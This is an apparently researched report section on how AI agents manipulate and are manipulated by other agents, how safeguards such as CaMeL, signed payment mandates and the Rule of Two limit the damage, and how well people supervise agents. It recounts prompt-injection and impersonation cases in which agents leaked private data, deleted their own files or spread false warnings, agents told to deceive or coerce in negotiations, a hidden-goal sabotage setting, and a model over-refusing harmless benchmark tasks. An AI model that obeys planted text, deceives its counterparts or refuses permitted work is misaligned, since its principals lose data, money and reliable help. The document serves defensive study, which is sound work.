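*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues that classifies such attacks, describes web pages with text that agents read but people never see. A site can also detect that a visitor is an agent and show it a different page. The manager could therefore read the caterer's menu herself and find nothing wrong with it. In one study the paper cites, instructions hidden in web pages changed the models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases.

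Some of the most detailed examples come from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email, a chat server, their own files and the ability to run commands. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them fail. The study reports individual cases, not success rates. Because the attackers were people, it is better evidence of how agents respond to manipulation than of how well they manipulate others.

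In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write rules for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit them, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash obeyed by trying to persuade another agent to shut down and by removing people from the server who were on a planted ban list. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to manipulate that agent too.

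Shapira and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems, not a bug that developers can fix.

### Claims an agent cannot check

Agents also have few ways to verify who sent a message. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel they had been using, Ash noticed that the account's ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier exchange, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and configuration files when the researcher asked.

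Agents can rightly reject a false claim and still check it badly. Another researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly disbelieved the email, but they confirmed their view by asking the chat account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support.

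An agent's reputation is also hard to verify, because one party can register many agents and have them vouch for each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. For example, a caterer with a hundred positive reviews from other agents may have written all of them. Reid and colleagues report that investigators could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people.

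### Wearing an agent down

An agent can give up limits in a long exchange that it would keep in a short one. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash offered to remove that researcher's name, but the researcher dismissed this and each later offer as inadequate. Ash deleted all the names from its memory and then agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its whole memory file. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training agents to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible.

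An attacker can also keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for every model the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

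At those rates, an attacker can expect one success in about 200 attempts against Opus and one in 12 against Gemini. A person might give up before the 200th attempt, but an agent can keep writing messages for hours at little cost. Real attackers should succeed less often than the competitors, who could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Repetition also doesn't always work. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent refused more than 14 variations of the same attack.

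### Borrowed powers

Suppose the caterer's agent can't open the manager's files, but her own agent can. If the caterer's agent asks for "background" on the conference and her agent sends the whole email thread, including the budget and the rival quotes, the caterer has used access that nobody gave it. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Such misuse is hard to spot in a log, because an authorised agent opened every file.

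*Agents of Chaos* documents repeated manipulation of agents. A researcher got an agent named Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails by claiming the request was urgent, though most of the emails had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but when asked for the full email, it sent it with the number included. It had recognised a suspicious request but had not worked out what the researcher was entitled to see. According to Shapira and colleagues, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks to them most urgently, most recently or most coercively.

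### How a rumour gains authority

A false message can become more convincing as it passes between agents. Suppose a salad packer's rival has its agent falsely post on a trade forum that the packer may have a salmonella problem. A wholesaler's news agent puts "possible contamination" in its daily summary without the source. The wholesaler's purchasing agent pauses orders from the packer as a precaution. The caterer's agent sees the pause and tells customers that the wholesaler has suspended the packer for contamination. The manager's agent finds the forum post, the wholesaler's pause and the caterer's notice, and cancels the lunch.

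Only the rival's agent manipulated anyone. The other agents made fairly ordinary decisions, but as they passed the claim on, they dropped the word "may" and the claim gained more respectable sources. The wholesaler's pause is especially persuasive because wholesalers don't usually give up sales for no reason.

The manager's agent also counted one source three times. Suppose 1% of packers have a contamination problem, and a report of one is ten times as likely when the problem is real. A single report raises the probability to about 9%, and three independent reports raise it to about 91%. At 91%, the agent should probably cancel. But all three reports came from one post, so the probability was only about 9%, and the agent should have contacted the packer first.

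Agents have misled one another even without a manipulator. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

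Deliberate falsehoods can spread quickly. A researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it a made-up warning that a named man was dangerous, and Ash emailed the warning to its contacts within minutes. True warnings can spread the same way. One of two Claude agents told the other that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. The other agent had been complying with the requests but said it would stop.

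### Agents told to manipulate

Smith and colleagues provide the best measurements of agents manipulating other agents. In one setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the other, and tried six models in that role against Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. When told to negotiate fairly instead, the first agent got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs.

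| Instruction | Got its preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Deception worked best partly because it caused fewer breakdowns. Under persuasion and coercion, the target often offered a compromise and the first agent turned it down. The coercion runs allowed fewer messages, so the 44.7% figure for coercion may be too high.

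In another setting, two AI agents doing research shared a forum, and one had a hidden goal of steering the other towards an unproductive line of work. The manipulation raised the rate at which the other agent changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by over 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models, including GPT-5.4, had little or no effect as the manipulator.

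When one agent had to approve another's requests, deception again worked best. The approving agent usually identified threats as threats and disregarded them, so an agent that resists threats may still be easy to deceive. Agents told to persuade without making anything up still made false claims in 57% of those conversations, so an instruction to be persuasive may lead to deception that the principal never asked for.

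These experiments measure how well agents manipulate when told to, so they don't show how often agents do so unprompted. How much a model manipulates in one task is also a poor predictor of how much it will in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five settings, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055.

### Are better models harder to fool?

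There is good evidence that recent models are better at resisting crude attacks, such as the fake awards in Microsoft's marketplace. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in product specifications like those a supplier might send. The instructions succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5.

But size alone doesn't explain this. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the easiest to hijack. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted persuasion better than the 72-billion version by 16.8 percentage points. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that GPT-4o was easier to sway than GPT-4o mini when judging other models' answers. Larger models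 may understand a persuasive argument better, or their training may have made them more agreeable. These models are old, but the results make it doubtful that resistance comes automatically with capability.

The software around a model can affect an agent's vulnerability to manipulation more than the model does. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) planted text in the files that hold an agent's standing instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model in both, the attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and 13.3% of the time in Claude Code. Claude Code also completed far less of its legitimate work during the attacks (36.7% against 83.3%), so some of its apparent safety may come from doing less.

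More capable models are also better at manipulating other agents. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker models at making a harmful action look like a necessary part of the target's task. As with bargaining, the manager may gain nothing if both sides upgrade to better models. Her agent also can't work out by reasoning alone whether a distant packer has salmonella. A smarter agent may be more likely to check, but it still needs a source that the liar doesn't control.

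People will probably give more power to agents that are harder to fool, which could raise the average loss per attempted attack. If attacks succeed 5% of the time against an agent that can spend $500, each attempt costs the agent's principal up to $25 on average. If a better model cuts the success rate to 0.5% but the principal raises the limit to $50,000, that average could reach $250.

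## Safeguards against manipulation between agents

Suppose the manager's agent has two quotes for the conference lunch, $4,600 from one caterer and $5,400 from another. The more expensive caterer's agent then falsely claims that its rival has closed and that the date will go to someone else unless the manager pays within a minute. The message might also hide a command to pay a firm she has never heard of. Most safeguards defend against only one or two of these three tactics (a false fact, a false deadline and a planted instruction).

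Some safeguards only make manipulation less likely to work. Others make a particular outcome impossible by design, however persuasive the message, provided the software has no bugs. These offer a stronger guarantee, but only against the outcomes their designers thought to rule out.

### Training models to resist

Developers can fine-tune a model so that it gives its principal's instructions priority over text in emails, web pages and other agents' messages. The company using the agent can add simpler measures, such as marking outside text as untrusted or repeating the principal's request after it. All of these rely on the model's learned behaviour, so they make manipulation less likely to succeed but can't rule it out.

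Attacks on recent models can have very low odds of success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams where one agent delegates office, banking and travel tasks to others, with malicious instructions planted in the data the agents read. With no added protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

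Each model faced 949 attacks, so by the 3/*n* rule GPT-5.5's true rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 0.3%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero success rate as immunity, because the public hijacking competition produced successful attacks on every model. Flash Lite's low rate is less impressive because it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks too.

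Training can also make a model too cautious. Fable 5 refused so many harmless tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues reported its results both with and without the refusals. They suspect the model recognised that the benchmark was built around attacks. If so, ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

In the lunch example, this training helps mainly with the hidden command. It helps less with "My rival has closed", which is a claim rather than an instruction. The claim could easily be true, and an agent that ignored everything sellers told it couldn't shop. The manager also can't train a commercial model herself, so she can only choose which one to use.

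### Keeping outside text away from decisions

CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and limits what a fooled model can do. Based on the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle the lunch like this:

1. A privileged model reads the manager's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program: ask each caterer for a quote, extract the price and date from each reply, choose the cheapest suitable one, and pay the deposit.
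2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When a caterer replies, a second, quarantined model reads the message. It has no tools. It can only hand back values that the program asked for, such as a price.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules, for example that money may go only to a firm the manager named.

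The hidden command fails by design, because the model that reads it can't pay anyone and the program that can pay was finished before the message arrived. The deadline has no effect either, since the program has no step for paying early.

The expensive caterer's false claim that its rival is closed might still work. Suppose the program is written to use one caterer if the other is unavailable, and the quarantined model fills in the rival's availability from the expensive caterer's message. The lie then makes the program take a branch it already contained. Researchers call this branch steering, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a similar design for agents that operate a computer remained vulnerable to it.

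The labels offer a way to close this gap. The manager could add a rule that only a caterer itself can report that it has closed. Nikolaou and colleagues go further and check the whole program before any tool runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Adapting one of their patterns, she could require

**A**[¬*pay* **U** *contact_rival*],

which means that on every path through the program, no payment happens until the agent has contacted the rival.

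She would have to choose her rules carefully. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues bars any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. That makes sense for paying a known bill, but it would block every purchase at a quoted price, since the quote comes from the seller. For shopping, a more workable rule would allow any price up to a limit.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Peters-Gill and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that, in designs of this type, untrusted text can't influence protected results except through permitted routes. The proof covers the design, but a particular program may fall short of it. The same paper found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, so a value can keep a "trusted" label that it shouldn't have.

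### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL has to plan before it sees any outside information. If a caterer replies that its sister firm now handles conferences, an ordinary agent would write to the sister firm, but CaMeL can't unless its plan already includes a step for referrals.

Estimates of the cost vary a lot. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67% on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, and note that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Later tests were much less flattering:

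| Source | CaMeL's success on harmless tasks | Comparison | Attacks that beat CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with *SecureClaw*'s own defence | 0 of 629 |
| *AgentSys* (2026) | 30% | 64% with no defence | 0% (31% with no defence) |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also found CaMeL slow, at 26.6 seconds per task compared with 4.3 for its own design. All three papers propose competing defences, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, so their results may understate what CaMeL can do. Still, an assistant that fails two out of three tasks is hard to sell, even if it is secure.

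CaMeL seems to reduce performance less as models get better at planning. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. That is still a large drop for an agent that books lunch, but it may be reasonable for one that can move millions of dollars.

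### A gap between protected agents

Giving every agent in a team its own CaMeL doesn't protect the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents. An orchestrator had to get job applicants' details from a database agent, summarise them, and have a messaging agent send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to send the details to an outside email address.

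The first two agents stuck to their programs. But the orchestrator copied the summary, including the planted line, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats a request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it wrote a program that sent the details to both Julie and the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchical team with at least two agents and one untrusted source, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass on what they read.

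The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two channels. One contains the instruction, which can't include anything that came from a tool. The other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no CaMeL and 0.2% with separate CaMeLs. With multi-CaMeL, none of the 4,745 attacks succeeded. The extra protection lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

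This works for a hierarchy in which each agent takes orders from a single parent and every agent follows the protocol. The manager can arrange that within her own team, but she can't make the caterer's agent join, so her agents have to treat everything it sends as data. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave interactions between equals to future work.

### Fewer powers and the Rule of Two

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and powers its present task needs. An agent that collects quotes from caterers has to write to them, but it doesn't need a payment card or the staff's medical records. If it has no way to pay, it can't be pressured into paying to meet a deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists least privilege as an established security control available to companies that deploy agents.

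Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, stops fewer attacks than CaMeL but interferes less with harmless tasks. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, it let through 24 of 629 attacks (3.8%) and completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. *Agent-Sentry* found a larger loss of usefulness on its own benchmark, where Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but usefulness fell to 69.2%, and attributes this to the limits of any list of allowed actions. Permissions also do little to prevent poor choices among permitted actions, so an agent with permission to pay either caterer can still pay the wrong one.

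Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a simple test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

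The manager could drop any one of the three. Without [A], her agent would read messages only from suppliers she has vetted, though a vetted supplier could still lie. Without [B], it could talk to anyone but would have no card, budget or private files, so someone else would have to make the purchase. Without [C], it could read everything but couldn't pay or send anything on its own. Meta's example travel assistant takes this last approach and asks a person to confirm each reservation or deposit.

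Buying from an unfamiliar seller requires all three, so the rule effectively forbids unsupervised purchases from such sellers unless a reliable check replaces the person. She might try to get round this by splitting the job between an agent that reads quotes and an agent that pays. That can work if the first agent passes on only a price and a name from her list. If it passes on free text, the paying agent is still processing untrustworthy input, so the split doesn't prevent boundary laundering.

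Meta supports the rule with worked examples rather than test results. It says the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or users who confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't make the false closure less believable.

### One purchase under signed mandates

A mandate is a signed, checkable record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in 2025, is built on mandates. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps, which for the lunch would go roughly as follows.

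The manager asks for a lunch costing at most $5,500 from any of three named caterers. Her agent repeats back what it thinks she wants, as AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires, and drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. A separate screen shows her both. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids language models from running this screen, because a manipulated agent could otherwise show her one thing and have her sign another. She approves with her fingerprint, and the screen signs the mandates. The mandates name her agent's cryptographic key, so another agent that steals them can't use them.

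After she leaves, her agent agrees on a menu and a price with a caterer, who signs the order. The agent then prepares two closed mandates for this exact order and signs them with its key. Each contains a hash of the order, a short code computed from the order's contents. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

The checks come next, all in ordinary code. The credential provider, which holds her card details, compares the payment with her limits and issues a token for it. The caterer compares the order with what she said the agent could buy. The caterer's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. Her agent gets signed receipts at the end. If one of her conditions remains unresolved, the caterer or the credential provider can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase herself.

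AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits she can set, including permitted payees, a price range, payment dates, the number of repeat payments and a total budget. The total budget is easy to forget, but without one, a limit of $5,500 per payment with 12 monthly payments allows $66,000 in total.

These checks stop the planted instruction, because the unknown firm isn't on her list. They also stop a bill for $6,000. An earliest payment date would make the deadline somewhat less effective, although her agent could still sign within the minute and schedule the payment for later. The checks don't stop the false closure, because $5,400 to a listed caterer is within every limit.

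### Why a valid mandate does not show a sound choice

Every signature on the $5,400 lunch order is genuine. Together they prove that the manager allowed this kind of purchase, that her agent chose this order, and that nobody altered it afterwards. They don't record why the agent turned down the $4,600 quote, so they don't reveal that a lie had led it to do so before it signed anything.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AP2 in general. It identifies 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight of them high-risk in at least one setup. One of the eight is poisoning what an agent reads before it signs. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight, but on a system they had built themselves, because no complete public deployment existed. So we know these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed in practice.

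AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to bound the damage. If the caterer delivers a decent lunch, the lie can cost the manager at most $900, the gap between her $5,500 limit and the rival's $4,600. If it delivers nothing, she could lose the full price unless she gets it back in a dispute. A limit of $4,800 would have blocked this purchase, but she would have needed to know the going rate to set it, and it would also have blocked honest quotes of $5,000.

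Verified identity has the same weakness. It would stop an impostor from posing as the rival and announcing its closure, but a properly identified caterer could still lie about somebody else. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

Proof of authorisation can even help the party that lied. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces a record of what the user authorised, which *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes as support for resolving disputes, not for preventing fraud. The record would help the manager if the caterer served the wrong menu, but it would help the caterer if she complained about the price, because she did authorise up to $5,500. She would need the messages to show that the caterer lied.

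### Reputation and shared logs

A seller's lies are easier to punish if buyers keep its messages and compare them. Suppose a caterer wins a contract worth $1,000 in profit by falsely claiming that a rival has closed, and being caught would cost it $10,000 in future business. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 10%. One busy manager might notice 2% of such lies. If twenty buyers pool their logs, they might find that the rival served lunch to three of them last week. The chance of catching the lie could then easily pass 10%.

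This deterrent disappears if the caterer can start again under a new name for $500, because lying is then profitable even if it is certain to be caught. A useful reputation system therefore needs identities that are expensive to replace, such as those tied to registered businesses, and some protection against sellers who review themselves.

The evidence for reputation as a safeguard is weak so far, since reputation only partly curbed dishonesty in the experiment with expert sellers. Sellers who could read shared logs would find it easier to police a cartel, so it would be safer to give the logs only to the platform or an independent auditor.

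### A compulsory wait

A market could also refuse to process a payment until the buyer has three offers or a day has passed. No message can then make an agent pay within the minute. The wait also gives the rival time to reply, which would expose the false claim that it had closed. In Microsoft's marketplace experiment, agents mostly took the first offer, which suggests that such a rule would help, but the experiment didn't test one.

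The manager could build the same wait into her own payment tool, but some deadlines are real, and a caterer with another customer ready to pay will sell to that customer. If the platform makes every buyer wait, nobody can get ahead by paying sooner, and the caterer gains nothing by setting a one-minute deadline. So the safeguard puts each buyer at less of a disadvantage when all of them have it.

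A waiting period doesn't help if the kitchen floods on the morning of the conference and she needs lunch by noon. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, which would give manipulators a reason to invent them. The three offers must also come from separate businesses, or the caterer could register two fake competitors with worse menus.

### Referring the decision to a person

Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions into three tiers. In the green tier, the agent can read non-sensitive information after a basic check. In the yellow tier, it asks for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files. In the red tier, which covers irreversible or externally visible actions, it needs full approval.

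The manager's deposit would be red, but so would every email to a caterer, and she'd have to approve each request for a quote. Tallam and Miller report that tiers like these preserve over 90% of legitimate work while blocking all simulated attacks, but they cite a 2014 guide to access control, which long predates today's agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a newer test, measured how much useful work agents still complete when some actions need approval, but it simulated the human approvals.

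A threshold based on price alone is easy to exploit. If a caterer guesses that she reviews anything above $1,000, it can ask for $950 now and $950 tomorrow, so the threshold should apply to the running total. Better triggers for the lunch would have been a deadline shorter than the time she needs to answer, or a claim about a competitor that only the seller has made, since either would have sent the decision to her.

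If she doesn't answer within the minute, the agent must treat that as a no. The agent must also state in its request where each claim came from. If it asks "Rival closed. Pay $5,400?", it passes the lie on to her. "The $5,400 caterer says its rival has closed, and the rival has not confirmed this" gives her a reason to call and check. CaMeL's labels could supply that wording automatically. Whether people decide well when asked is a separate problem.

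### Which safeguard catches what

| Safeguard | False closure | False deadline | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | May doubt it | May doubt it | Usually ignores it |
| CaMeL | Blocked only if the rules require the rival's own word | Blocked by design | Blocked by design |
| No power to pay | Agent may still believe it | Cannot trigger a payment | Cannot trigger a payment |
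| AP2 mandate | Passes, with a capped loss | Passes, unless she sets an earliest payment date | Blocked if the payee isn't listed |
| Reputation and logs | Deterred, if lies come to light | Deterred, if lies come to light | Deterred, if lies come to light |
| Compulsory wait | Exposed if the rival replies | Blocked by design | Delayed |
| Referral to a person | Depends on her judgement | Blocked if silence means no | Depends on what she sees |

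A false claim that a rival has closed is the hardest manipulation to stop because it looks like useful information. Software can verify which firm made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The rule that only the rival can announce its own closure works because a rival that is open has no reason to say it is closed. For many other claims, such as "our kitchen passed its inspection", the buyer needs a source with no stake in the sale.

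### Who can put them in place

The manager's company can restrict what its agents access, follow the Rule of Two, run CaMeL, and decide when an agent must ask her, all without anyone's permission, but training is up to the model's developer.

AP2 also works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for online shops and shopping agents. According to UCP, AP2 mandates take effect only when the business and the platform both support them, so a manager whose caterers don't support AP2 gets none of its protection. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't yet specify how a mandate should pass through a team of agents.

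In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, took on AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common standards. It says members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on agent authentication, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair its group on payments. These companies' involvement makes adoption much more likely, but several of them also sell agents or payment services, and small caterers have no obvious say in the rules.

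Reputation systems, shared logs and market-wide waits need a platform or an agreement among firms. The open web may have neither, so there the manager should probably rely only on the safeguards she runs herself.

Those safeguards are enough to defeat this lie, and they require one extra message to the rival. But they don't make lying unprofitable, because the caterer loses nothing by trying and can send the same message to the next buyer, whose agent may not check.

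## Whether people can supervise agents well

When the manager's agent refers the $5,400 quote to her, the safeguard works only if she reads the request and thinks about it. The third premise of the case for human oversight, that people can notice and stop harms that automatic checks miss, depends on the assumption that she will. Designers of factories and aircraft have made a similar assumption for decades, but it is less reliable than it sounds.

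### The irony of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem. When engineers automate an industrial plant, they usually leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

Operators lose skills they don't use, so someone who has watched a plant run automatically for years may be little better than a beginner at running it by hand. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

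Watching a system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

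These problems get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Operators stay in practice when a plant fails every day, but not when it fails once every two years. Similarly, if the manager's agent has booked every lunch for two years and then gets stuck on the morning of a conference, she may no longer know which caterers deliver at short notice or what they charge.

Bainbridge also pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If people's judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how they can tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. This matters less where checking a decision is much easier than making it. For example, the manager can see that a menu contains nuts even though she couldn't compare 40 caterers in a minute.

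*The ironies of automation*, a review of the argument thirty years later, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It relied on reported cases, so it couldn't establish how common the ironies are. Today's agents still make many mistakes, so their supervisors get more practice than operators of a well-run plant. If Bainbridge is right, supervision will get harder as agents make fewer mistakes.

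### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to AI agents. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Supervising an agent well takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. Extended use of AI systems weakens all three.
3. Developers design agents to work smoothly, and provide little that would counteract this.
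4. Therefore, people get worse at supervising agents by doing it.

Some of the effects behind premise 2 are immediate. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring). They can also see so many approval requests that they stop paying attention to them (approval fatigue). Other effects take months, as when a developer who no longer writes code loses the ability to judge it.

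Some of the evidence for the immediate effects comes from people who work with agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' complaints about how dull the work is.

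Most of the evidence for lasting decline comes from other kinds of work. It includes an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and older research on operators who supervised machines. It would be surprising if none of these effects applied to supervisors of agents, but premise 2 is still better supported for fatigue over an afternoon than for decline over a career. A study that tested the same supervisors before and after a year of the work would settle the question.

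Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. An agent that learns to make good plans instead of bad ones then raises its approval rate by 60 percentage points. If a tired reviewer approves 97% of both, better plans don't raise the rate, but a confident summary that is easy to skim might still raise it to 99%. Training on the tired reviewer's clicks would reward such summaries, which make the next reviewer less likely to look closely.

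These numbers are invented, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". It depends on developers using routine approvals as a training signal without checking them independently. A developer could break the loop by training only on approvals that a second, careful reviewer had confirmed.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, but they have to authorise an agent's actions as its plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. They seem right that supervising an agent is harder, but this doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code did change how they supervised, by approving less and interrupting more.

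Another objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them, and that training on the preferences of tired people could make matters worse. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models, which they see as further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the problem. But this trend also weakens their argument about tired people, whose preferences can't distort training that doesn't use them.

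The remaining objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving people clearer explanations and records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can make up for a long shift or a badly chosen reviewer. Researchers have tested part of this with agents.

### Errors that reviewers miss

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web while showing its user a plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

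In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. Together, participants and the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three types of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

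The third study compared an improved checklist with the original display. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each.

| | Original display | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The better tool saved time but left people more confident in their mistakes and didn't help them find more errors. Twelve people is a small sample, and a different design might do better. Still, these participants missed nearly half the errors even though they had nothing else to do and knew that an answer might be wrong.

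Checking only the answer can also miss errors in how the agent reached it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two sources aren't independent.) One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team found the problem only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

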